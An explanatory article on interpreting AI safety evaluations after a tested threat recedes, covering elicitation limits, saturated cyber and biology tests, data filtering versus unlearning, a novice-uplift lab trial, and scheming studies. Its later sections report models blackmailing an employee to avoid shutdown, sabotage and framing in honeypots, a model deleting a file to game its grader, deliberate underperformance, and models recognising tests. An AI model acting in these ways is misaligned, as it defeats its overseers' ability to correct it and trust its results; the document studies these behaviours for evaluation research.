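# AI safety evaluations after the threat they test for has receded

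## What does it mean for a tested threat to recede?

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside tester runs on an AI model before release, to help decide whether to release it and with what protections. The best-known ones test whether a model can help with biological weapons, break into computer systems, or do AI research without people. Each is based on someone's understanding of a danger at a particular time, and the danger can change afterwards. A threat has receded when it has become less likely, less severe or different in form since testers designed the test for it. Testers may well keep running the test, out of habit or because nobody is sure the threat has receded.

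After a threat recedes, the remaining uses of a test for it depend on which part of the original reasoning has changed, so that reasoning has to come first.

### From a worry to a release decision

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure in four steps. Evaluators work out how a system could cause harm, design proxy tasks that safely stand in for the dangerous activity, and try to get the model to do those tasks. If the model succeeds, the result triggers some action, such as holding back the release until someone has dealt with the risk. Many developers have published rules that fix this last step in advance by stating which safeguards will follow if a model reaches a given level of capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments".

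*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) works through an example from computer security. An official must decide whether to allow an AI system that might let ordinary software developers attack critical infrastructure. The official worries only about insiders, meaning developers who already work at the power station or the waterworks. This is the threat model, a stated account of who could cause harm, with what access and means, and against what target. Insiders can already program and they know the site, so there is little point in testing whether the model can program or scout the target from outside. They may lack the skill of moving from one machine to the next inside a network, so the proxy task tests the model on that. The example sets the threshold at code that moves through the network and does damage, such as wiping a server, in 10% of attempts.

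A model that scores 4% passes, but the pass supports a release only if the attackers are insiders, the ability they lack is moving through the network, the testers tried hard enough to make the model succeed, and 10% is about where the damage starts to matter. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to write down such assumptions and defend them to outside experts, because they distrust unstated premises in general. When a threat seems to have gone away, evaluators can also use the list to look for what changed.

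Testers also need to know whether they measured capability, propensity or safeguards. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when pushed to do its best, for example whether it can exploit a security flaw hidden in a program. A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it is free to choose, for example whether it admits that it cannot finish a routine coding job honestly or fakes the result. A safeguard evaluation measures whether the protections around a model hold, for example whether a cleverly worded request gets the finished product to give instructions for growing a pathogen. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, places capability tests before the developer adds guardrails and safeguard tests after.

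The categories are hard to tell apart in practice. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) describes a system that has excellent communication skills but little tendency to manipulate, and so may do badly at a persuasion task. A tester would be wrong to read its low score as inability, because the score comes from the system's inclinations. A high score can also mislead testers about ability. Gekker and colleagues report that an AI system, scored on whether its output matched a certain file, deleted the file, output nothing and got nearly full marks.

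### Four ways to recede

The simplest case is a model that lacks the capability or has lost it, perhaps because the developer kept the dangerous material out of the training data. An earlier model's success at the task then no longer shows that the present model is dangerous. The rest of the threat is unchanged. Attackers still have the same goals, and the whole threat returns with the next model that can do the task.

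A threat can also seem to have receded when it has not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports a trial in which PhD-level experts wrote a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. Experts with help from Opus 4.6 averaged a score of 0.52 and 6.6 critical errors, against 0.61 and 5.6 for those who had used the previous model, Opus 4.5. Those figures suggest that the danger shrank a little. But the Opus 4.6 group had three days and the Opus 4.5 group had four, and Anthropic found the newer model stronger across its wider set of biology tasks. A score can also fall because of poor elicitation, meaning that the testers' prompting, tools and training failed to bring out the model's full ability. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) makes the general point that a success establishes that the model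 has the ability, while a failure is weak evidence that it does not.

A threat can also recede because the model's behaviour changes while its ability remains, as when a model that could still fake its results stops doing so. Evidence that the model can do something then no longer supports the conclusion that it will. This matters a great deal where the harm depended on the model's own choices, but much less for misuse, where a person supplies the intention. Someone who steals the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) can train the reluctance out of it, so the capability finding stands. Good behaviour in a test also doesn't establish good behaviour in use. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) objects to inferring how models behave in deployment from their answers to written scenarios, and a model may also behave better because it recognises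 that it is being tested.

Attackers can also change their aims, methods or tools while the model and its score stay the same. This can undermine the proxy task because, as Barnett and Thiergart point out, failure on a proxy is reassuring only if nobody could do the dangerous thing without being able to do the proxy. In the infrastructure example, insiders might lose interest and outsiders take their place. Outsiders need to scout the target, a step the testers deliberately left out, and they may buy stolen passwords instead of working their way through the network. The 4% would still be a correct measurement, but it would no longer bear on the attack that anyone is likely to try. "Recede" would describe only part of this change, since the threat from outsiders would have grown as the threat from insiders shrank.

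Evaluators can notice such a change only if someone recorded which attacker the test assumed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) finds that developers' thresholds often don't specify whether the attacker is a novice or an expert. Those thresholds provide no fixed attacker to compare the new one with.

The last possibility is that the model, its behaviour and the attacker are all as before, and people have revised their estimate of the harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm, worked out through an explicit model of the risk. A toy version shows what follows. Let *N* be the number of attacks that people attempt in a year, *D* the damage from a successful one, and *u* the amount by which the model raises an attempt's chance of success. The added harm per year is then

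*H* = *N* × *D* × *u*

and a developer who will accept at most *H\** has to set the threshold at *u\** = *H\** / (*N* × *D*). Say the limit is $10 million a year, and analysts expect 20 attempts at $50 million each. The threshold is one percentage point. If better evidence brings the estimate down to two attempts a year, the threshold rises to ten points. A model that adds five points fails under the old estimate and passes under the new one, although nothing about the model has changed. What broke is the inference from the score to the decision. And if *N* × *D* ever drops below *H\**, the threshold exceeds 100%, so no result could change the decision, however accurate the test.

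Real thresholds do move, though not always so cleanly. In the virus trial, Anthropic had earlier registered an average below 4.5 critical errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. After consulting experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, which it thought better reflected the obstacles people meet when they take a complicated protocol into a laboratory. A group averaging three errors would have triggered the warning only under the old threshold. The actual average of 6.6 was above both thresholds, so the revision did not change the result in this case.

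A lower estimate of marginal risk may not mean that a threat has receded. Gekker and colleagues define marginal risk as the increase over what other technology already makes possible, and distinguish it from absolute risk, the direct risk from a system. Marginal risk falls whenever rival models catch up, but this makes the world no safer. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that comparing each new model with earlier AI systems, rather than with people working without AI, can gradually make intolerable risk look normal. Anthropic avoids some of this problem in its work on biological and related weapons by using a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2023.

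### When every model passes

A test also stops being informative when all the models score alike, either because none of them can do the task or because all of them can. In the second case, testers call the test saturated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists low saturation among the qualities of a benchmark (a standardised test) that is useful for comparing models, because a saturated benchmark cannot track their progress.

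Scores at the bottom and top of a test's range have very different implications for a release decision. Anthropic's system card includes a test in which models must design DNA fragments that assemble into a dangerous virus and also evade the screening used by gene synthesis companies. No model could reliably do both. This result is of little use for comparing the models, but it is still some reason to release any of them.

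Anthropic calls most of its dangerous-capability tests "rule-out" evaluations, meaning that a low score is reason to conclude that a model lacks the capability. A high score shows only that the test can no longer rule the capability out, not that the model has it. Saturation, when models score near the top of the scale, is therefore close to the opposite of a receded threat, since the models' ability may exceed what the test can measure. Developers tend to stop running the test in either case, so the two can look the same to an outsider who only counts the tests. Anthropic left out biology tests that had saturated with the previous model, and said that it was discontinuing one of its suites of AI research tasks.

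This happened in three areas at once with Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic described its automated tests for the higher of two weapons thresholds, which concerns help to state programmes, as "largely saturated". The threshold covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but in practice these were biology tests. Anthropic ran no chemical evaluations of its own and left nuclear and radiological ones to a partnership with the US Department of Energy. It based its conclusion that the model stayed below the threshold mainly on trials with human participants and on experts probing the model by hand.

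Anthropic wrote that the model had saturated all of its current cyber evaluations, which was somewhat overstated. The model scored about 100% on Cybench, a set of public hacking challenges, where a challenge counts as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeds. But it scored only 66% on CyberGym, which uses known flaws in real software, with a single attempt at each task. Anthropic's better argument was that its own staff had seen abilities in the model that none of these tests captured. The problem has since become widespread. Axios, in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*, reported in July 2026 that testing firms were building new benchmarks around longer and more realistic attacks, and the co-founder of one security company called the public ones "useless".

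The third area was automated AI research, where the threshold was the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The model had passed most of the automated tests, so Anthropic based its judgement mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. It asked them whether three months of better tooling could make the model a drop-in replacement for such a researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model was already capable enough. Anthropic contacted those five, concluded that they had been thinking of a different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 of 16.

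METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, found several faults in this survey and in how Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report used it (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). The lowest answer on offer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so a respondent who chose it might have meant 1% or 45%. Following up only the worrying answers could bias the overall result towards reassurance. One of the five respondents never directly answered the question but was counted as a "no", which METR considered a significant issue in the summary of its original review (METR, 2026). METR nevertheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, largely because of other evidence, including its own evaluations and months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a risky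 field of science. Anthropic's conclusion was therefore probably right, although its survey was weak evidence for it.

### Two errors

Testers who think a threat has receded can make two opposite mistakes. False reassurance is a drop in concern larger than the result justifies, as when someone treats a shorter trial or a discontinued test as evidence of a smaller danger. Over-preparation is testing or protection that takes more resources than the reduction in expected harm justifies, as when a team keeps defending against insiders who lost interest long ago. Gekker and colleagues describe the consequences of both. A test that misses a dangerous capability can lead to a disastrous decision, while one that is too strict restricts useful models for no benefit. An overly strict test may also damage the testers' credibility, and over-preparation can then lead to false reassurance later, because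 people ignore the testers when a real risk appears.

For a given amount of evidence, reducing the risk of dropping a test too early increases the risk of keeping it too long. Suppose a team drops a test after three clean results in a row. It saves money, but it will sometimes drop a test whose threat is still there. If it waits for ten clean results, it will make that mistake less often, but it will spend years testing for threats that have gone. Better evidence would reduce both errors, but gathering it takes money and expert time, and past some point gathering more is itself over-preparation.

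*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that current tests are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour, so a developer that waits for certainty before relaxing its precautions will keep them indefinitely. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research, but admitted that the margin was unclear. It still produced a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, written to the standard that crossing the threshold would have required. Some of that work was unnecessary if the model was far below the threshold, but Anthropic preferred doing it to making its compliance depend on a judgement that it called difficult and subjective.

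## Has a dangerous capability gone, or has the test stopped finding it?

Suppose one model solves 40% of a set of hacking tasks and its successor solves 5%. The successor may lack the ability. It may have the ability, but the testers' prompts and tools don't bring it out. The developer may have suppressed the ability in a way that somebody else can reverse, or the model may have done badly on purpose. Any of these could produce the 5% score, so testers have to change something and see what happens to the score.

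If elicitation was weak, the score rises when testers give the same model clearer instructions, more time, more attempts or better tools. If the developer suppressed the ability, these changes may help little, but a small amount of further training restores the score, much faster than it would teach the task to a model that had never learned it. The speed matters because a capable model can learn most tasks eventually. If the ability is absent, better prompts and tools don't raise the score, and further training raises it only as fast as the model would learn any new task. A model that was deliberately underperforming would do worse in tests than in its work elsewhere.

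Testers often get a result that fits two of these explanations. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 gives an example. Anthropic asked models to plan and carry out a 24-hour, $10,000 project to design 30 proteins that would bind to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5, a more powerful Anthropic model, produced all 30. An early version of Opus 5 tried twice. In one attempt it gave up on part of the goal and produced 17 unranked designs. In the other it produced nothing and stopped responding for the last eight hours. It kept getting stuck checking its own work.

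Anthropic treated this as a limitation of the model. It used the result to help justify its conclusion that Opus 5 was less dangerous than Mythos 5 in biology, although the two had scored about the same on automated tests. Anthropic may well be right, but a user who made the model stop checking after an hour might get much more out of it. In that case the set-up would have partly caused the failure, and three runs are too few to tell whether it did.

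### Why one round of testing gives a lower bound

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for deciding whether a model's dangerous abilities require safeguards. Under these rules, OpenAI treats the result of any one-time elicitation attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model may do in real use.

The reasoning is simple enough to write down. Let *s*(*m*) be the score that a model gets with elicitation method *m*. Testers try a set of methods *T* and report the best score. After release, other people try a set *A*, which includes everything in *T*, since they can copy the testers. Then

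max of *s* over *T* ≤ max of *s* over *A*

because the best of a few methods cannot beat the best of a larger collection that contains them. *T* stops growing on the day the testing ends, but *A* keeps growing as people build better tools. A model can therefore become more dangerous in use without any change to the model itself. (The inequality applies to true scores. A measured score can still be too high, through luck or a fault in the grading.)

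A test with too few attempts can also miss an unreliable capability that an attacker could still use by trying repeatedly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, has a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower" on an industrial control system. Anthropic's card reproduces the institute's finding that only an earlier model, Mythos Preview, had ever completed it, in 3 attempts out of 10. If 30% was that model's true success rate, a tester would have had a 70% chance of seeing only failure with one attempt, and a 34% chance with three.

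Testers can narrow the gap, and OpenAI's framework lists the main ways. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, because a refusal scores zero whether or not the model could do the task. They choose the most powerful settings and the best available scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of long tasks. If the developer plans to release the weights, testers should also train the model further on the dangerous task, because anyone who downloads it could do the same. OpenAI adjusts this extra training to the access it expects attackers to have. This saves work, but a closed model's score then understates what a thief could do with stolen weights.

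The framework also provides for more intensive "deep dives": probing by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Outside teams help because they bring methods that the developer's staff didn't think of, and so enlarge *T*. However, the automated tests come first, and if a model stays below their warning levels, OpenAI's internal safety group may decide that nothing further is necessary. Weak elicitation in the automated tests can therefore prevent the deep dives that would have exposed it. Outside testing also happens only if OpenAI judges that a release warrants it and if it is "available and feasible".

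Anthropic used several of these methods on Opus 5. For the biology tests, it ran several snapshots of the model saved during training and a "helpful-only" version without the safeguards, and reported the highest score on each test. ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn a flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. To check whether the model was stopping too soon on this test, Anthropic had the software tell it to keep trying whenever it stopped without full success. The average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 stages out of 16. Stopping early was evidently a small part of what limited the model's score, though the experiment did not test other kinds of help.

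### Checking the test on a known case

An AI evaluation needs a positive control, meaning a model known to have the capability being tested, especially when scores have fallen. Laboratories do the same when they test blood for a virus. They also test a sample known to contain the virus, and if that sample comes back negative, the patient's negative result can't be trusted. An AI evaluation that used to work may stop detecting a capability without anyone noticing, because its software or graders have changed.

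The easiest control is to run the same test on another model that can do the task. Anthropic ran Mythos 5 on the same hacking tests as Opus 5, and Mythos 5 did very well, so the tasks were possible and the graders could recognise success. This doesn't prove that the testers saw the best Opus 5 could do, because prompts and tools that suit one model may work badly with another, as the protein project perhaps illustrates.

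When no available model naturally has a hidden ability, testers can train a model to have one and give it to colleagues who don't know whether the ability is there. If the colleagues miss it, their failure to find such an ability in a new model is only weak evidence that the ability is absent. Finding it shows that their methods can work, but an ability planted with a short burst of training may be easier to bring out than one that a model acquired over months.

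*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared language models trained from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The models had the same architecture and the same amount of training, so the unfiltered one was an unusually close control. When it correctly answered questions that the filtered models got wrong, the missing text was the obvious explanation.

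The researchers also had another language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They then gave the filtered models these questions with and without a passage containing the answer. The models did well with the passage, so they could evidently read the questions, follow the format and pick an option. This rules out confusion about the test as the reason for their low scores without the passage and shows that they lacked the facts. Other evaluations could use this design with little extra work, by supplying the one thing testers believe is missing and checking that the score recovers.

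Evaluators also need to check whether a model without the capability can pass the test. *Deep Ignorance* used a public set of four-option questions about hazardous biology, on which guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped every question that three other language models could answer from the options alone. Even so, the filtered models' scores often rose when they were trained on deliberately false biology. Because false statements could not have taught the models true ones, the researchers suspected that they had learned shortcuts. A team that looks only at the raw score could conclude that a capability has gone when the model has only lost a shortcut, or that the threat has returned when the model has only learned a new one.

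### Taking a capability out, and never putting it in

Developers have several ways to weaken a dangerous capability, and a low score means something different after each.

Unlearning trains a finished model further to suppress particular knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful text while trying to preserve the rest. It worked well as long as nobody altered the model, and pushed scores on the multiple-choice questions slightly lower than filtering did. But retraining on the dangerous subject brought the knowledge back fairly easily, and even retraining on ordinary encyclopaedia text undid much of the protection. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues, who in 2023 described such changes as a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath.

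After unlearning, a low score more likely means that the capability is suppressed than that it is gone. Whether this matters depends on who can change the model. Suppression may be enough if users can reach the model only through the developer's own service and cannot retrain it. If anyone can download the model, a low score alone doesn't show that it is safe, because users may be able to restore the capability by retraining.

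Filtering removes dangerous material before the model learns from it. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to compile a list of warning terms from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. Their stricter filter discarded every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which came to 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in the final phase. The milder filter worked the same way in the main phase, but in the final phase it passed suspect documents to a second program, which assessed their meaning and kept those it judged harmless, so that 4.96% were discarded. Screening took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

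The filtered models fell to about chance when they had to judge each answer without seeing the others. The researchers found no loss in general knowledge or common-sense reasoning. The models also withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models treated with existing unlearning methods, and harmless retraining left their scores unchanged. Judged by relearning speed, this looks much more like an absent capability than a hidden one.

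The result may not carry over to the most powerful systems. The models were small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the team trained them only until the unfiltered version got 50% on the biology questions. A much more capable model might work out some of the missing facts from the science that remains in the training data. The questions also tested only knowledge, while making a weapon requires planning, practical skill and the ability to fix mistakes.

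The other limit, which came from the experiment with the passages, is that a filtered model may find what it never learned if it can search the web. A tester therefore has to say whether the capability is absent from the model alone or from the whole product. O'Brien and colleagues add that a person who can find the text with a search tool could also read it unaided, so the model adds less harm. But no defence they tried, alone or in combination, withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the relevant text.

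### Leaving out the training: Claude Opus 5

A developer can also choose not to teach a model a skill. Anthropic wrote that it "did not deliberately train" Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and that any skill the model has at them probably came from general improvement. SecurityWeek, a trade publication, reported that Anthropic presented the model's weakness at building attacks as a deliberate result of this choice. The difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 varies greatly from test to test.

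| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets with at least some success, OSS-Fuzz | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Complete exploits, OSS-Fuzz | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working exploits in 250 attempts, Firefox | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Exploits that run arbitrary code, ExploitBench | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attacks solved, CyScenarioBench | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* distinguishes finding a weakness in software from developing an exploit, an attack that uses the weakness. People often treat these as one skill. Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, built around a collection of open-source programs, involves both. Opus 5 almost matched Mythos 5 at getting some result from a program, but produced less than a third as many complete exploits. In the Firefox test, where the model starts from known crashes, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of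 attempts and Opus 5 in 52.4%.

The gap in building exploits is real on these tests, and Mythos 5 serves as the positive control. Anthropic also examined a sample of Opus 5's cyber transcripts and saw no sign of deliberate underperformance that would have changed the results. Showing that the omitted training caused the gap is harder, because it would take a second Opus 5, identical except for training on cyber tasks. Mythos 5 is a different and generally more powerful model. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the gap only "in part" to the omitted training.

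Comparing Opus 5 with Claude Sonnet 5 gives more reason for doubt. Anthropic described Sonnet 5 in nearly the same terms, as a model whose cyber skills probably emerged without targeted training. Sonnet 5 produced no complete exploits on ExploitBench and solved 3.3% of the multi-stage attacks. Opus 5, also without targeted training, produced 99 and solved 33.7%. It also made about six times as many working Firefox exploits as its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Omitting the training may have limited Opus 5's cyber ability, but that ability still rose as the model got better at programming in general. A developer who omits the training and assumes the threat has receded may find that the next general improvement brings it back.

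The UK AI Security Institute reached a different conclusion about the size of the gap. It had an early version of Opus 5 attack three simulated networks, with a generous budget for each attempt, and judged that it performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 completed the entire attack on a simulated company network in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network that no model had completed, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any previous model, but it completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models.

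These findings probably don't contradict Anthropic's. The institute builds its networks with common faults such as outdated software and reused passwords, and an attacker can exploit many of those without writing a new browser exploit. Someone attacking a small, badly defended company might therefore find Opus 5 nearly as useful as Mythos 5, but someone who needs a new way into Chrome would not. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in its latest system card. The tests Anthropic names are again mainly about exploits, so they show a wide gap in that skill but don't contradict the institute's finding about weak networks.

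### A trial that found no clear benefit from AI help

The capability that matters for misuse is what a person can do with the model, and the best way to measure it is to watch people try. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such experiment in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

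Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody gave them instructions, and they had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate filters that block dangerous exchanges, so these cannot explain the result.

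The researchers had decided in advance to count how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result is too imprecise to show whether AI helps novices make viruses, so reporting it as "AI does not help novices make viruses" would be false reassurance. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. AI help might have cut the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubled it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group would have had the higher success rate.

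So few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues had planned it on the assumption that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. With the success rate they actually saw, they calculated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have missed even a tripling of the odds, to a success rate of about 17%, roughly one time in four.

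The researchers also combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. (The upper limit matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) They chose this analysis after the study, so it carries less weight than the result they had committed to in advance, but it is more informative. For these participants and models, a modest benefit is the best guess, no benefit remains possible, and a fivefold benefit is very unlikely.

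The partial results favored the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group. Some people in that group might have finished if they had been given more than eight weeks.

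A real attacker would have a harder job in some respects, because the trial supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified the DNA work. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. Testing beginners at eliciting help from AI suits a threat model about casual novices, but a determined group would spend longer learning to get good answers. The trial also had no positive control. A third group tutored by an experienced biologist would have shown whether eight weeks was long enough for even excellent help to make a difference.

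How far the result applies to newer models depends on why AI helped so little. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people learn by doing and that is hard to convey in text. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single AI model, which fits this explanation. If tacit knowledge is the full explanation, better advice in text won't change the result much.

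The other explanation is that the advice was bad. Hong and colleagues noticed that models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND. It found frequent incorrect advice in the participants' conversations with the models, so tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. It also found that advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026. A 2026 model recommended the right DNA fragments and assembly method, both of which a mid-2025 model had got wrong.

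If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the null result began to go out of date as soon as the models improved. Most of the models in the trial dated from the first half of 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 became available on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. By June 2026 Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Those actors have far more skill and money than the novices in the trial, so Anthropic's judgement doesn't show that a novice would now succeed. Even with accurate advice, a novice would still have to keep the cells alive. To find out whether novices can now succeed, researchers would have to repeat the trial with current models, and with more participants or easier tasks so that more than nine people finish.

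## What does it show when a bad behaviour no longer appears in tests?

In 2025, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 often resorted to blackmail in a test where later Claude models never do. The later models can still write a threatening email, so the change must be in their tendencies or in how they respond to the test. Anthropic may have changed their general disposition, which should also improve their behaviour in untested situations. It may have trained them on scenarios so similar to the test that they learned to behave well in few other situations. Or the models may behave well because they recognise the test. A clean score doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would mean that the danger has receded much.

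### The blackmail experiment

Anthropic published the experiment in June 2025. In one version, a model handles a fictional company's email and has the goal of serving American interests. The emails show that the company is about to shut the model down and wipe it, that an employee called Kyle is in charge of the wipe, and that he is having an affair. The model can accept the decision, argue against it, or threaten to expose Kyle unless he cancels the wipe. Researchers call such a scenario a honeypot because it gives the model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

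Some models misbehaved even after identifying what they were doing. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead because a shutdown would end its service to American interests.

Anthropic tested 16 models. The software developer Simon Willison reported that models from every company sometimes resorted to blackmail, leaks to competitors or similar acts when nothing else would prevent their replacement or achieve their goals. A model doing ordinary office work almost never has to choose between blackmail and being replaced, so even a high rate in the test is weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail anyone in practice. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it knew of no such case in real use.

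### Why the blackmail stopped

The German technology news site heise reports in *Anthropic finds answer* that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test. To explain the change, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic first had to explain the blackmail, and they considered three possible causes. Anthropic's training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident. Habits from training on other tasks might have carried over badly. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on what it had absorbed from its original training text.

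The researchers attributed the blackmail mainly to the gap in Claude 4's safety training, nearly all of which was ordinary chat, with no tasks in which the model acts through tools such as email. They think the model took the prompt for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs usually do in fiction. Two experiments support this. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which suggests that the safety training was tied to the character "Claude" and had less effect outside it. The researchers also trained a model on made-up stories about well-behaved AIs, and it misbehaved less even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. With a larger set of stories, plus documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, the blackmail rate in one experiment fell from 65%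 to 19%.

The researchers also compared several kinds of further training on Claude Sonnet 4. The table gives the average misbehaviour rate across three honeypots, which gave the model chances to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
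| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users on the users' own dilemmas | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

The 10,000 examples did surprisingly little, even though each showed an AI declining a temptation much like those in the test. Examples that gave the reasons for declining did far better. In the advice examples, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, yet they worked as well as the larger honeypot set with about one twenty-eighth of the text. Most of that benefit depended on the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles more closely.

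The larger honeypot set and the advice set therefore produced the same score on the test but had different effects elsewhere. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour on broader automated audits that the researchers had kept out of training. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of Anthropic's general assessment. Kutasov and colleagues call training on test-like scenarios risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without reducing it much in general.

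Anthropic had already released models with this problem, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which it trained on scenarios built like the honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate dropped almost to zero, but *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the same work, adds that the model misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training. Comparing the two models on blackmail alone would have shown almost no difference. The series of perfect scores that heise reports also begins with Haiku 4.5, and training on similar scenarios is an obvious explanation for its score.

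That explanation works less well for Opus 4.5, which scored 0% without training of that kind. It also behaved better in unfamiliar situations, as one would expect if its disposition had changed. Kutasov and colleagues caution, however, that the 0% describes performance on their current tests and that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they haven't tried.

A model might also have read about the test, and could then recognise the story of Kyle and the emails at once. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which had finished their initial training on large amounts of text before Anthropic publicly described the scenario. Later models' training text could include it, because the story was widely reported and Anthropic was preparing to release the test materials for other developers to use.

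### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Models were already fairly good at this by mid-2025. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study in which nine models classified 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests, so a model's statement that it is being tested is weak evidence that it can tell tests from real use.

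A model's recognising a test makes the result misleading only if the model then behaves differently. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developer's aims while secretly pursuing others. As a proxy, they counted covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They trained two OpenAI models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. A few serious failures remained. OpenAI also warned that the models might have become better at noticing tests, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

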